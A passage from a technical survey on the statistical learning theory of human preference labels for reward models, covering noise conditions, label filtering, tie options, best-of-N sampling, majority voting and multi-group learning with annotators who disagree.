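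This doesn't by itself violate either noise condition, because η(x) already includes changes from one occasion to the next. It also doesn't translate directly into a margin for comparisons. Someone whose scores drift by 20 points will still put a 90-point answer above a 30-point one and be unreliable mainly on close pairs. A smooth η predicts this pattern, which gives a = 1.

More seriously, the less consistent half of the raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. On those prompts, the best possible rule depends on which raters the developer keeps, and a large margin in the resulting labels wouldn't show that the choice of raters was right.

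Part of this pattern may come from the scale, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing or down-weighting such raters would improve a reward model.

The theory also assumes that labels are independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a rater's state shifts during the work and changes the labels. This is hard to check because public datasets usually contain the prompt, the answers and the vote, but not always a reliable rater ID. If tired raters make mistakes in runs, n votes contain less information than the n independent votes assumed in the bounds.

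### Testing without repeated votes

A dataset with one label per item can't be used to test η(x) directly, because the same x never appears twice. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, but their algorithm can test the consequences of bounded noise that matter for learning a half-space through the origin.

Let v be the half-space that a learner has found, and v* the unknown best one for the dataset. Let D be the share of items on which they differ, q the share of labels that v gets wrong, and D′ the share of those wrongly predicted items on which v and v* differ. Wherever the two differ, exactly one of them matches the label. So v makes q·D′ mistakes that v* avoids, and v* makes D − q·D′ mistakes that v avoids. The error of v minus the error of v* is

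2q·D′ − D.

If the items are Gaussian, D is proportional to the angle between v and v*. If the labels also flip at a constant rate and v is nearly right, the items that v gets wrong are nearly Gaussian too, so D′ is about the same as D. The difference is then about (2q − 1)·D, which can't be positive when q is below 1/2.

The tester isn't given v*, but it can check that D and D′ are close to their Gaussian values for every possible v* by comparing moments strip by strip, like the 2026 test by Diakonikolas and colleagues described earlier.

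Under bounded noise, the items that v gets wrong look like a Gaussian sample with some items removed. They may not look Gaussian themselves, because the wrong labels may cluster in one region. The tester therefore checks only that their moments in each strip aren't too large.

If the test passes, the error of v is within ε of the lowest error of any half-space through the origin on that dataset, whatever the labels are. The test passes with high probability when the items are Gaussian, the best boundary goes through the origin, and the noise is bounded with a known h. The 2026 test also covers other boundaries.

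The test can pass even when bounded noise doesn't hold. If one pair in a billion is an exact coin flip, a dataset of ordinary size will almost certainly contain none, and the test will pass as often as it would without them. A failure is also hard to interpret, because it may only mean that the items aren't Gaussian. Features taken from a language model probably aren't, so for preference data the test is more useful as a check on the learned rule than as evidence about raters.

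As with the 2026 test, the running time grows quickly as h shrinks. When every label is a fair coin flip, learning is trivial because all half-spaces are equally good, but testing is hard. The tester would have to certify that no half-space through the origin beats guessing, and Goel and colleagues prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that this takes more than polynomial time.

### Dropping the ambiguous pairs

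Developers often try to make labels cleaner by discarding items that raters disagree on. For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of people's preferences between images, 9 to 19 people scored each image and the developers required an agreement level of 0.9. *MER 2026* (2026), a competition on recognising emotions, had three raters compare two descriptions of a video for each of 1,000 items, and kept only the 380 with a consensus. The public version of HelpSteer2 also leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement.

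Suppose we collect three votes on each pair and keep only the pairs where all three agree. Among the kept pairs, the odds that the label is 1 are η³ to (1 − η)³, so the log odds triple. If votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the kept labels follow it too, with all reward gaps tripled. A 60–40 pair becomes a 77–23 pair, and h rises from 0.2 to 0.54.

Filtering does not make an exact coin flip any less noisy, though, and its three votes match a quarter of the time. In the earlier example where 54% of items were coin flips, they would still make up 23% of the kept data, all with unanimous labels. For smooth reward gaps, filtering lowers the constant C but leaves a = 1. A stricter filter that requires nine of ten raters to agree works better, keeping only 2% of exact coin flips.

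The guarantee then covers only pairs like those the filter keeps. This is harmless if the filter drops only true near ties. If 10% of pairs have margins below 0.1, getting all of them wrong adds less than 0.01 to the excess error. But the MER filter removed 62% of its items. If the average margin among those were 0.3, a model that guessed at random on them would add about 0.09 to its excess error on the full population.

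Some evidence suggests that selecting data helps in practice. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set hardly improved a reward model, while curated pairs improved it steadily. But people checked fewer than 500,000 of the curated pairs in full and an automatic process handled the rest, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping near ties.

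### Letting raters call a tie

A tie button lets raters do some of the filtering themselves. Suppose a rater perceives the reward gap δ plus logistic noise, and calls a tie whenever the perceived gap is smaller in magnitude than a threshold c. The first answer then wins with probability σ(δ − c) and the second with probability σ(−δ − c).

If we drop the ties, the log odds among the remaining votes lie between δ and 2δ. A tie option can therefore at most double the margin of a close pair, and two equally good answers still split the remaining votes evenly. Dropping the ties also leaves fewer close pairs. With c = 1, raters call a tie 46% of the time when the rewards are equal. As with filtering, C gets smaller but a stays at 1.

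We could keep the ties as a third label instead. The difficult pairs are then those with a gap of about c, where people are split between "tie" and "the first is better". MultiPref has many of these. Among the pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner on 14.4%. The two groups chose opposite winners on another 9.2%.

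### Comparing the best with the worst

Developers can also avoid creating close pairs. A developer samples N answers to a question, has someone pick the best and the worst, and trains on that pair. The two can have nearly equal rewards only if all N answers do. If the rewards are independent and have a bounded density, the chance that all N lie within u of each other is at most of order u^(N−1). Best-against-worst sampling therefore changes the exponent from a = 1 for random pairs to a = N − 1.

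For example, suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of pairs with a gap below 0.1 falls from 19% with N = 2 to only 0.4% with N = 4. Comparing the best answer with a randomly chosen other answer doesn't have this effect, because the other answer may be the runner-up. For N = 4, about 13% of those pairs still have a gap below 0.1.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses what a Bradley–Terry model learns from such data when the chosen answer is the best of the N. It starts with a simplified version in which the rejected answer is a fresh random sample. In that version, if no single answer is very likely, the learned reward is close to (N − 1)·ln F plus a constant, where F is the share of possible answers that are worse.

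This puts answers in the right order, but the size of the gaps depends on N. The learned gap between an answer better than 90% of the others and one better than 50% is 0.59 for N = 2 and 4.1 for N = 8. These gaps reflect how the developer sampled the answers and don't measure how strongly people prefer one to the other. The gap between two answers also grows with the share of possible answers between them, so a developer can widen an important gap by sampling more answers in that range.

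With a larger N, the comparisons involve mostly very good and very bad answers, so the model learns little about the ones in between. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating answers is the bottleneck. When a chatbot has to choose between two good answers, they are also closer in quality than the pairs in its training data, so the favourable exponent doesn't apply to that choice.

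### Response times

People tend to take longer over close decisions, so response times might reveal near ties without extra votes. Echenique and colleagues use the drift diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates with random noise around a steady drift until it reaches the threshold for one of two options. The drift is larger when the options differ more. The choices alone, without the times, follow the logistic model.

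Let z be +1 or −1 depending on the choice, and let t be the response time. In this model, the average of z divided by the average of t is proportional to the drift. Echenique and colleagues estimate this ratio by finding the function g that minimizes the average of t·g²/2 − z·g. If the drift is linear in the options' features, the squared error of the estimate falls at a rate of 1/n.

Response times are most useful for clear preferences, where votes alone reveal little about the size of the gap, and much less useful for identifying near ties. In the standard version of the model, the average time for a pair with margin h(x) is h(x)/artanh(h(x)) times the average for an exact tie, where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. People who split 75 to 25 therefore take only 9% less time on average than people who split evenly, while people who split 98 to 2 take about half as long. Since individual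 times vary a lot, one slow answer is weak evidence of a near tie. Recording times also doesn't change η, so it can't make either noise condition hold.

### Majority votes

The most common remedy is to collect several votes per item and train on the majority. Suppose each rater is right 60% of the time, so h = 0.2. The majority of three raters is right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

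which raises h to about 0.30. But it takes three times as many labels.

If new items are free, we can use the bound V/(nh) to compare the two options for a total of N labels. Single votes cover N items and give a bound of 5V/N, while majority votes cover N/3 items and give a bound of about 10V/N. This comparison overstates the difference, because a wrong prediction adds 0.30 to the error measured on majority labels but only 0.20 to the error measured on single votes. The last column of the table measures all errors on single votes and omits constants and logarithms.

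| Votes per item | Majority is right | Margin h | Bound on excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.20 | 5.0 V/N |
| 3 | 65% | 0.30 | 6.8 V/N |
| 5 | 68% | 0.37 | 7.5 V/N |
| 9 | 73% | 0.47 | 8.3 V/N |

Collecting one vote per item works slightly better than collecting several. Repeated votes become the better choice if each new item costs more than about 0.7 times as much as a vote. Medical scans could cost that much, but generating another pair of chatbot answers usually costs far less than having a person compare them.

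Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, also compare keeping every vote with keeping only the majority. They assume Gaussian items and a linear score. If votes follow the logistic model and each item gets m votes, the variance of the learned direction falls like 1/m when the learner uses every vote, but only like 1/√m when it uses the majority. So for a fixed total number of votes, collecting m per item instead of one doesn't change the variance if the learner keeps every vote, but multiplies it by about √m if the learner keeps only the majority.

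Using majority votes works better than using all the votes when the model of the votes is wrong, for example because raters differ in reliability. As the number of votes per example, m, grows, the variance with majority votes still falls like 1/√m, whereas the variance with all votes stops improving.

Training on majority labels also makes predictions too extreme, because the model learns the probability that a majority prefers an answer instead of the probability that one person does. Cheng and colleagues show that the learned weights are too large by a factor of order √m. Zhang and colleagues' reward models for MultiPref fit this prediction. On pairs with high agreement, the model trained on majority labels gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on all votes. On pairs that most raters called a tie, the figures were 0.66 and 0.58.

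Experiments also favour single labels. In *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) prove an error bound for their method that is lowest with one label per item if raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. In their tests, one label per item was best even with much less reliable raters, including simulated raters for 1.2 million image labels and real crowdworkers who labelled 35,000 photographs. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion labels, where spreading a fixed budget over more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons.

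The advantage depends on how the learner estimates each rater's reliability. Khetan and colleagues compare each rater's labels with the predictions of the model they are training, which works even if no two people label the same item. An older method compares raters with one another. With that method, results on one set of images improved as the number of labels per item rose from one to five while the total number of labels stayed fixed.

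## 2026: annotators from groups that disagree

The theory so far treats all raters as one population, so η(x) averages over everyone who might label an item. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer answer A to answer B, the other 40% always prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake when voting. A randomly chosen rater votes for A with probability 0.6, so the pooled labels have a margin of h = 0.2. They look the same as they would if everyone preferred A but chose B by mistake 40% of the time.

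The best possible rule for these labels picks A. It has zero excess error, but it always gives two in five raters the answer they like less.

### What pooling does to a margin

Let a group with preference probability η₁ make up a share p of the raters, and let the rest have η₂. Then

2η(x) − 1 = p·(2η₁(x) − 1) + (1 − p)·(2η₂(x) − 1).

If both groups lean the same way, the pooled margin lies between their own margins. If they lean opposite ways, their weighted margins partly or wholly cancel. For example, suppose 60% of raters belong to a group that splits 70 to 30 for A, and 40% belong to a group that splits 80 to 20 for B. The groups' margins are 0.4 and 0.6, but the pooled labels split 50 to 50.

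Differences between individuals can have the same effect. Suppose each person prefers the longer of two answers until the difference in length passes a personal limit, and these limits vary smoothly from person to person. Each person's labels are noiseless, but the share of people who prefer the longer answer falls gradually through 1/2 around the median limit. The pooled labels therefore typically have a = 1, and the bounded-noise condition fails for every h.

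A large pooled margin doesn't mean that the rule serves every group well. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college admissions chatbot whose developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and would rather see something else, and the rest want the information, the pooled margin is h = 0.6. A learner quickly finds that the chatbot should leave the grant out. Most users gain a little, but low-income students lose advice they need to work out how to afford college. The votes record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them.

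Pooling can also make a Bradley–Terry model rank answers differently from the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the votes cover all pairs equally, a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to enough of them ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating another answer. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then A beats each of the others 60% of the time and B always beats C, so bounded noise holds with h = 0.2. But A's Borda count is 0.6 and B's is 0.7, so the reward model puts B first, while ERM over orderings would put A first.

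B may well be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last. But raters in the majority could return A to first place by pretending to like B least, which would lower B's average to 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this incentive to misreport.

### Learning for several groups at once

A developer could instead require a low error within each group. In multi-distribution learning, each of k groups has its own distribution of items and labels. The learner decides how many labels to collect from each group, and with high probability its error must be within ε of a target in every group at once. Learning each group separately takes k times as many labels as learning one, so the question is how much sharing labels across groups can reduce that total.

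If labels are noiseless and one rule in the class is right for every group, about (V + k)/ε labels are enough, ignoring logarithms. With no noise condition, the usual target is the lowest worst-group error that a single rule in the class can achieve. *The Sample Complexity of Multi-Distribution Learning for VC Classes* (Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2023) posed the number of labels needed to reach this target as an open problem. Later that year, *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (2023) showed that the answer is about (V + k)/ε². In both cases, the number of labels added by an extra group doesn't depend on V, and *The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* concludes that learning from many distributions is no harder than learning from one.

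Bounded noise lies between these two cases. It gives the fast rate for a single group, but Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) prove in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* that about (V + k)/ε labels are not enough for k groups, even with a fixed margin.

They assume that all groups share the same best possible rule and that the class contains it. The groups may differ in their items and in how noisy their labels are, and the learner may return a different rule for each group. This setting fits raters who have the same preferences but label with different amounts of care. The 2026 statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a common model in which each annotator has a number β that multiplies the reward gap, and any positive β gives the same best rule. The 60–40 example doesn't fit, because its two groups have opposite best rules.

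The algorithm that Hanashiro and colleagues propose works in rounds:

1. Draw labels equally from all the remaining groups and run ERM on the mixture. Because the groups share a best rule, the mixture has bounded noise too, so this takes about V/(hε) labels.
2. The resulting rule has a small excess error on average over the groups, so it must be good for at least half of them. To find out which, draw fresh labels from each group and measure the rule's error there.
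3. Assign the rule to the groups that pass, and repeat with the rest. After about log₂ k rounds, every group has a rule.

The second step needs the most labels. Telling an error of ρ from an error of ρ + ε takes about (ρ + ε)/ε² labels. Without noise that is 1/ε, but if a quarter of the labels are wrong it is of order 1/ε². ERM learns quickly because it compares two rules on the same labels, and the noise cancels wherever the rules agree. The test compares one rule's error with a fixed number, so the noise doesn't cancel. If the test could instead compare the rule with a near-perfect rule for that group, about 1/ε labels would be enough, but learning a near-perfect rule takes V/ε labels.

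### Why the testing cost is unavoidable

A learner might avoid the test, so Hanashiro and colleagues first show that any successful learner can serve as a tester. The tester runs the learner, then compares the rule under test with the learner's rule for each group, which takes only about 1/ε more labels per group. Learning therefore can't require far fewer labels than testing.

They then construct a hard test. One group has a single common item and V² rare items, each rare item with probability 2ε/V, and a quarter of all labels are wrong. The rule being tested always answers 0. Either this is correct for every item, or the correct answer is 1 for V randomly chosen rare items, which raises the rule's error by exactly ε.

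After n labels, the rare items have about 2Vεn labels in total. The hidden set adds about εn extra 1s, while chance variation in the number of 1s is of order √(Vεn). The extra 1s exceed this variation only when n is above about V/ε. Looking for individual items with too many 1s doesn't help, because until then each rare item has at most about two labels.

Finally, they give each of the k groups its own items and hide the set in at most one group. The learner doesn't know which group to look at, so it has to test all of them. The class still has VC dimension V, since no rule in it answers 1 on more than V items. When a quarter of labels are wrong in every group, the total cost is at least of order

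V/ε + k·min(1/ε², V/ε).

The next table uses k = 50 and omits constants and logarithms.

| V | ε | (V + k)/ε, as hoped | Labels needed, about | Each group separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01 | 7,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 105,000 | 600,000 | 5,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1,050,000 | 50,000,000 | 50,000,000 |

Joint learning saves labels only when V is well above 1/ε. For simple classes (small V) or strict targets (small ε), learning each group separately works as well as any other method, and the algorithm checks for this before it starts. The theorem requires both V and 1/ε to be at least 40 million, so the numbers only illustrate the scaling.

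These label counts apply if the target for each group is a known ceiling on its noise, or the largest of the groups' lowest possible errors. Matching each group's own lowest error, when that error is unknown, can require a further k·√V/ε labels. The proof compares two cases with the same overall share of 1s. In one, all items are equally noisy, while in the other, some items lean towards 1 and the rest lean more strongly towards 0. Distinguishing the cases requires repeated labels on the same item, and among V equally rare items the first repeat takes about √V draws. With a single group, constant flips and bounded noise require about the same number of labels, so this difference appears only with several groups. The true number of labels required might be as high as kV/ε.

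### A different best rule for each group

*A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (Sun, Chzhen and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the groups share a best rule. The n items come at random from one population, and the groups are sets of items that may overlap, such as medical questions and questions in Spanish. The learner must produce one predictor whose error within each group is close to that of the best rule in the class for that group.

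Without a noise condition, the excess error falls at the slow rate in n_g, the expected number of training items in group g. Earlier fast rates assumed that each group has a perfect rule. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends them to infinite families of groups under the same assumption, but its method is computationally intractable. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (2026) reaches the optimal 1/n rate if the choice of evaluation group doesn't depend on the sample.

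Sun and colleagues replace the perfect rule with a version of the Bernstein condition for each group. The predictor may choose among rules at random, with weights that depend on which groups the item belongs to. For an item in group g, let Z be the predictor's expected loss minus the loss of the group's best rule. The condition is

E[Z²] ≤ γ·E[Z] within the group, for every choice of weights.

This holds with γ = 1/h_g if the group has bounded noise with margin h_g and some rule in the class is the best possible one throughout the group.

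Even when the condition holds for each rule on its own, every learner can be limited to the slow rate. Suppose items a and c form one group, and b and c form another. The label of a is always 0, the label of b is always 1, and the label of c, which makes up half the data, is nearly a coin flip. The class contains only "always 0" and "always 1", so "always 0" is clearly better for the first group and "always 1" for the second. But a single predictor has to pick one answer for c, and if it picks the less likely one, it does worse on one of the groups than that group's best rule. If the more likely label leads by order ε, finding it takes about 1/ε² labels, which is the slow rate.

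### Sleeping experts

The method comes from online learning, where a learner makes predictions one at a time and sees the answer after each. An "expert" is a rule paired with a group. It is "awake" on items in its group and "asleep" on all others.

1. Give every expert a positive weight.
2. Take the training items one by one. On each item, rescale the weights of the awake experts so that they add up to 1, and use them to choose a prediction at random.
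3. When the label arrives, raise the weight of each awake expert whose loss was below the weighted average, and lower the weight of each one whose loss was above it. Each expert has its own learning rate, which adapts to its record. Sleeping experts have no loss on that item.
4. Save the weights from every step. For a new item, wake the experts for its groups, average their rescaled weights over all n steps, and use the averages to pick a rule at random.

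Adapt-ML-Prod, a known algorithm of this kind, limits how much the learner's loss can exceed any expert's. Let L be the logarithm of the number of experts, plus smaller terms, and let S be the sum of Z² over the training items in group g. Then the learner's total loss on those items exceeds that of the group's best rule by at most about √(L·S) + L.

If e is the learner's excess error in the group, the Bernstein condition makes S about γ·n_g·e at most. Up to constants,

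n_g·e ≤ √(L·γ·n_g·e) + L,

and solving for e gives a bound of order (γ + 1)·L/n_g, which is the fast rate. If the condition fails, S is still at most about n_g, so e is at most of order √(L/n_g) once n_g is above L. The learner runs the same algorithm in both cases and doesn't need to know which groups satisfy the condition, so a group with many near coin flips doesn't spoil the rate for the others. Under low noise with exponent a within a group, the bound falls like n_g^(−(1+a)/(2+a)), again up to logarithms.

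With 1,000 rules, 50 groups and 100,000 labels, a group that contains 2% of the items has n_g = 2,000. Ignoring constants and the smaller terms in L, its excess error is about 0.07 at the slow rate and 0.016 at the fast rate with h_g = 0.5. With the explicit constants, which are large, the fast bound for this group is above 0.4. Sun and colleagues prove the fast rate only for finite lists of rules, and the slow rate for infinite classes of finite VC dimension.

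### Why the two results agree

Hanashiro and colleagues find that the fast rate fails for many groups when they count the total number of labels needed to bring every group's error within ε of its target. Sun and colleagues find that it holds when they bound each group's error in terms of the number of labels from that group.

Suppose there are k separate groups of equal size. The sleeping-experts bound reaches ε once each group has about L/(h_g·ε) labels, or k times that in total. With L in the role of V, this is the number of labels needed to learn every group separately, which the lower bound allows. So the dependence on ε can stay fast, but learning the groups together then saves few or no labels. The February result is that a shared best rule saves the groups fewer labels than it does when labels are noiseless.

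The February algorithm can train on a mixture of groups because it assumes that one rule is best for all of them. The October method doesn't need this assumption, but it requires knowing which groups each item belongs to.

### What this means for preference data

Neither paper studies preference votes, so most of what follows is inference. If a developer doesn't record who cast each vote, neither result helps the 40% in the opening example. The reward model gets the same input for both groups, so its output must be the same for both.

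If the dataset records each rater's group, the item can consist of the question, the two answers and the group. The margin in the opening example then rises from 0.2 to 1, and the October guarantee applies to each group. A small group's error depends on its own votes, so a developer who wants equal accuracy across groups should collect similar numbers of votes from each group instead of sampling raters in proportion to the population. But the recorded groups have to be the ones that disagree. If raters in every age group split 60–40, recording their ages leaves h at 0.2.

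When groups share a best rule, having them judge the same pairs can reduce the number of votes needed. The February lower bound relies on each group having its own items. Suppose instead that every group votes on the same random pairs, in equal numbers and with margin at least h. A rule with excess error e on the pooled votes differs from the shared best rule on at most a fraction e/h of the pairs, so its excess error is at most e/h in every group. About V/(h²ε) votes in total are therefore enough, regardless of the number of groups.

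Many groups may also have only a few distinct tastes among them. *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions* (2024) considers the case where each of k groups has error below ε under at least one of m rules. About (mV + k)/ε labels are then enough. With 50 groups, five tastes, V = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is about 500,000 labels instead of 5 million. This assumes almost noiseless labels within each group. With noisier labels, testing which rule suits which group would probably require extra labels again.

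Accurate rules for each group don't settle which answer a chatbot should give if it has to give everyone the same one. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best single policy follows the average reward across types of user. In the opening example, if B's supporters care twice as much as A's, the average favours B, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. Finding that average requires extra information about the annotators. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, even with feedback from every type of user, no method that trains the chatbot directly on votes, as DPO does, can be both sample-efficient and sure to find the best policy in the long run.
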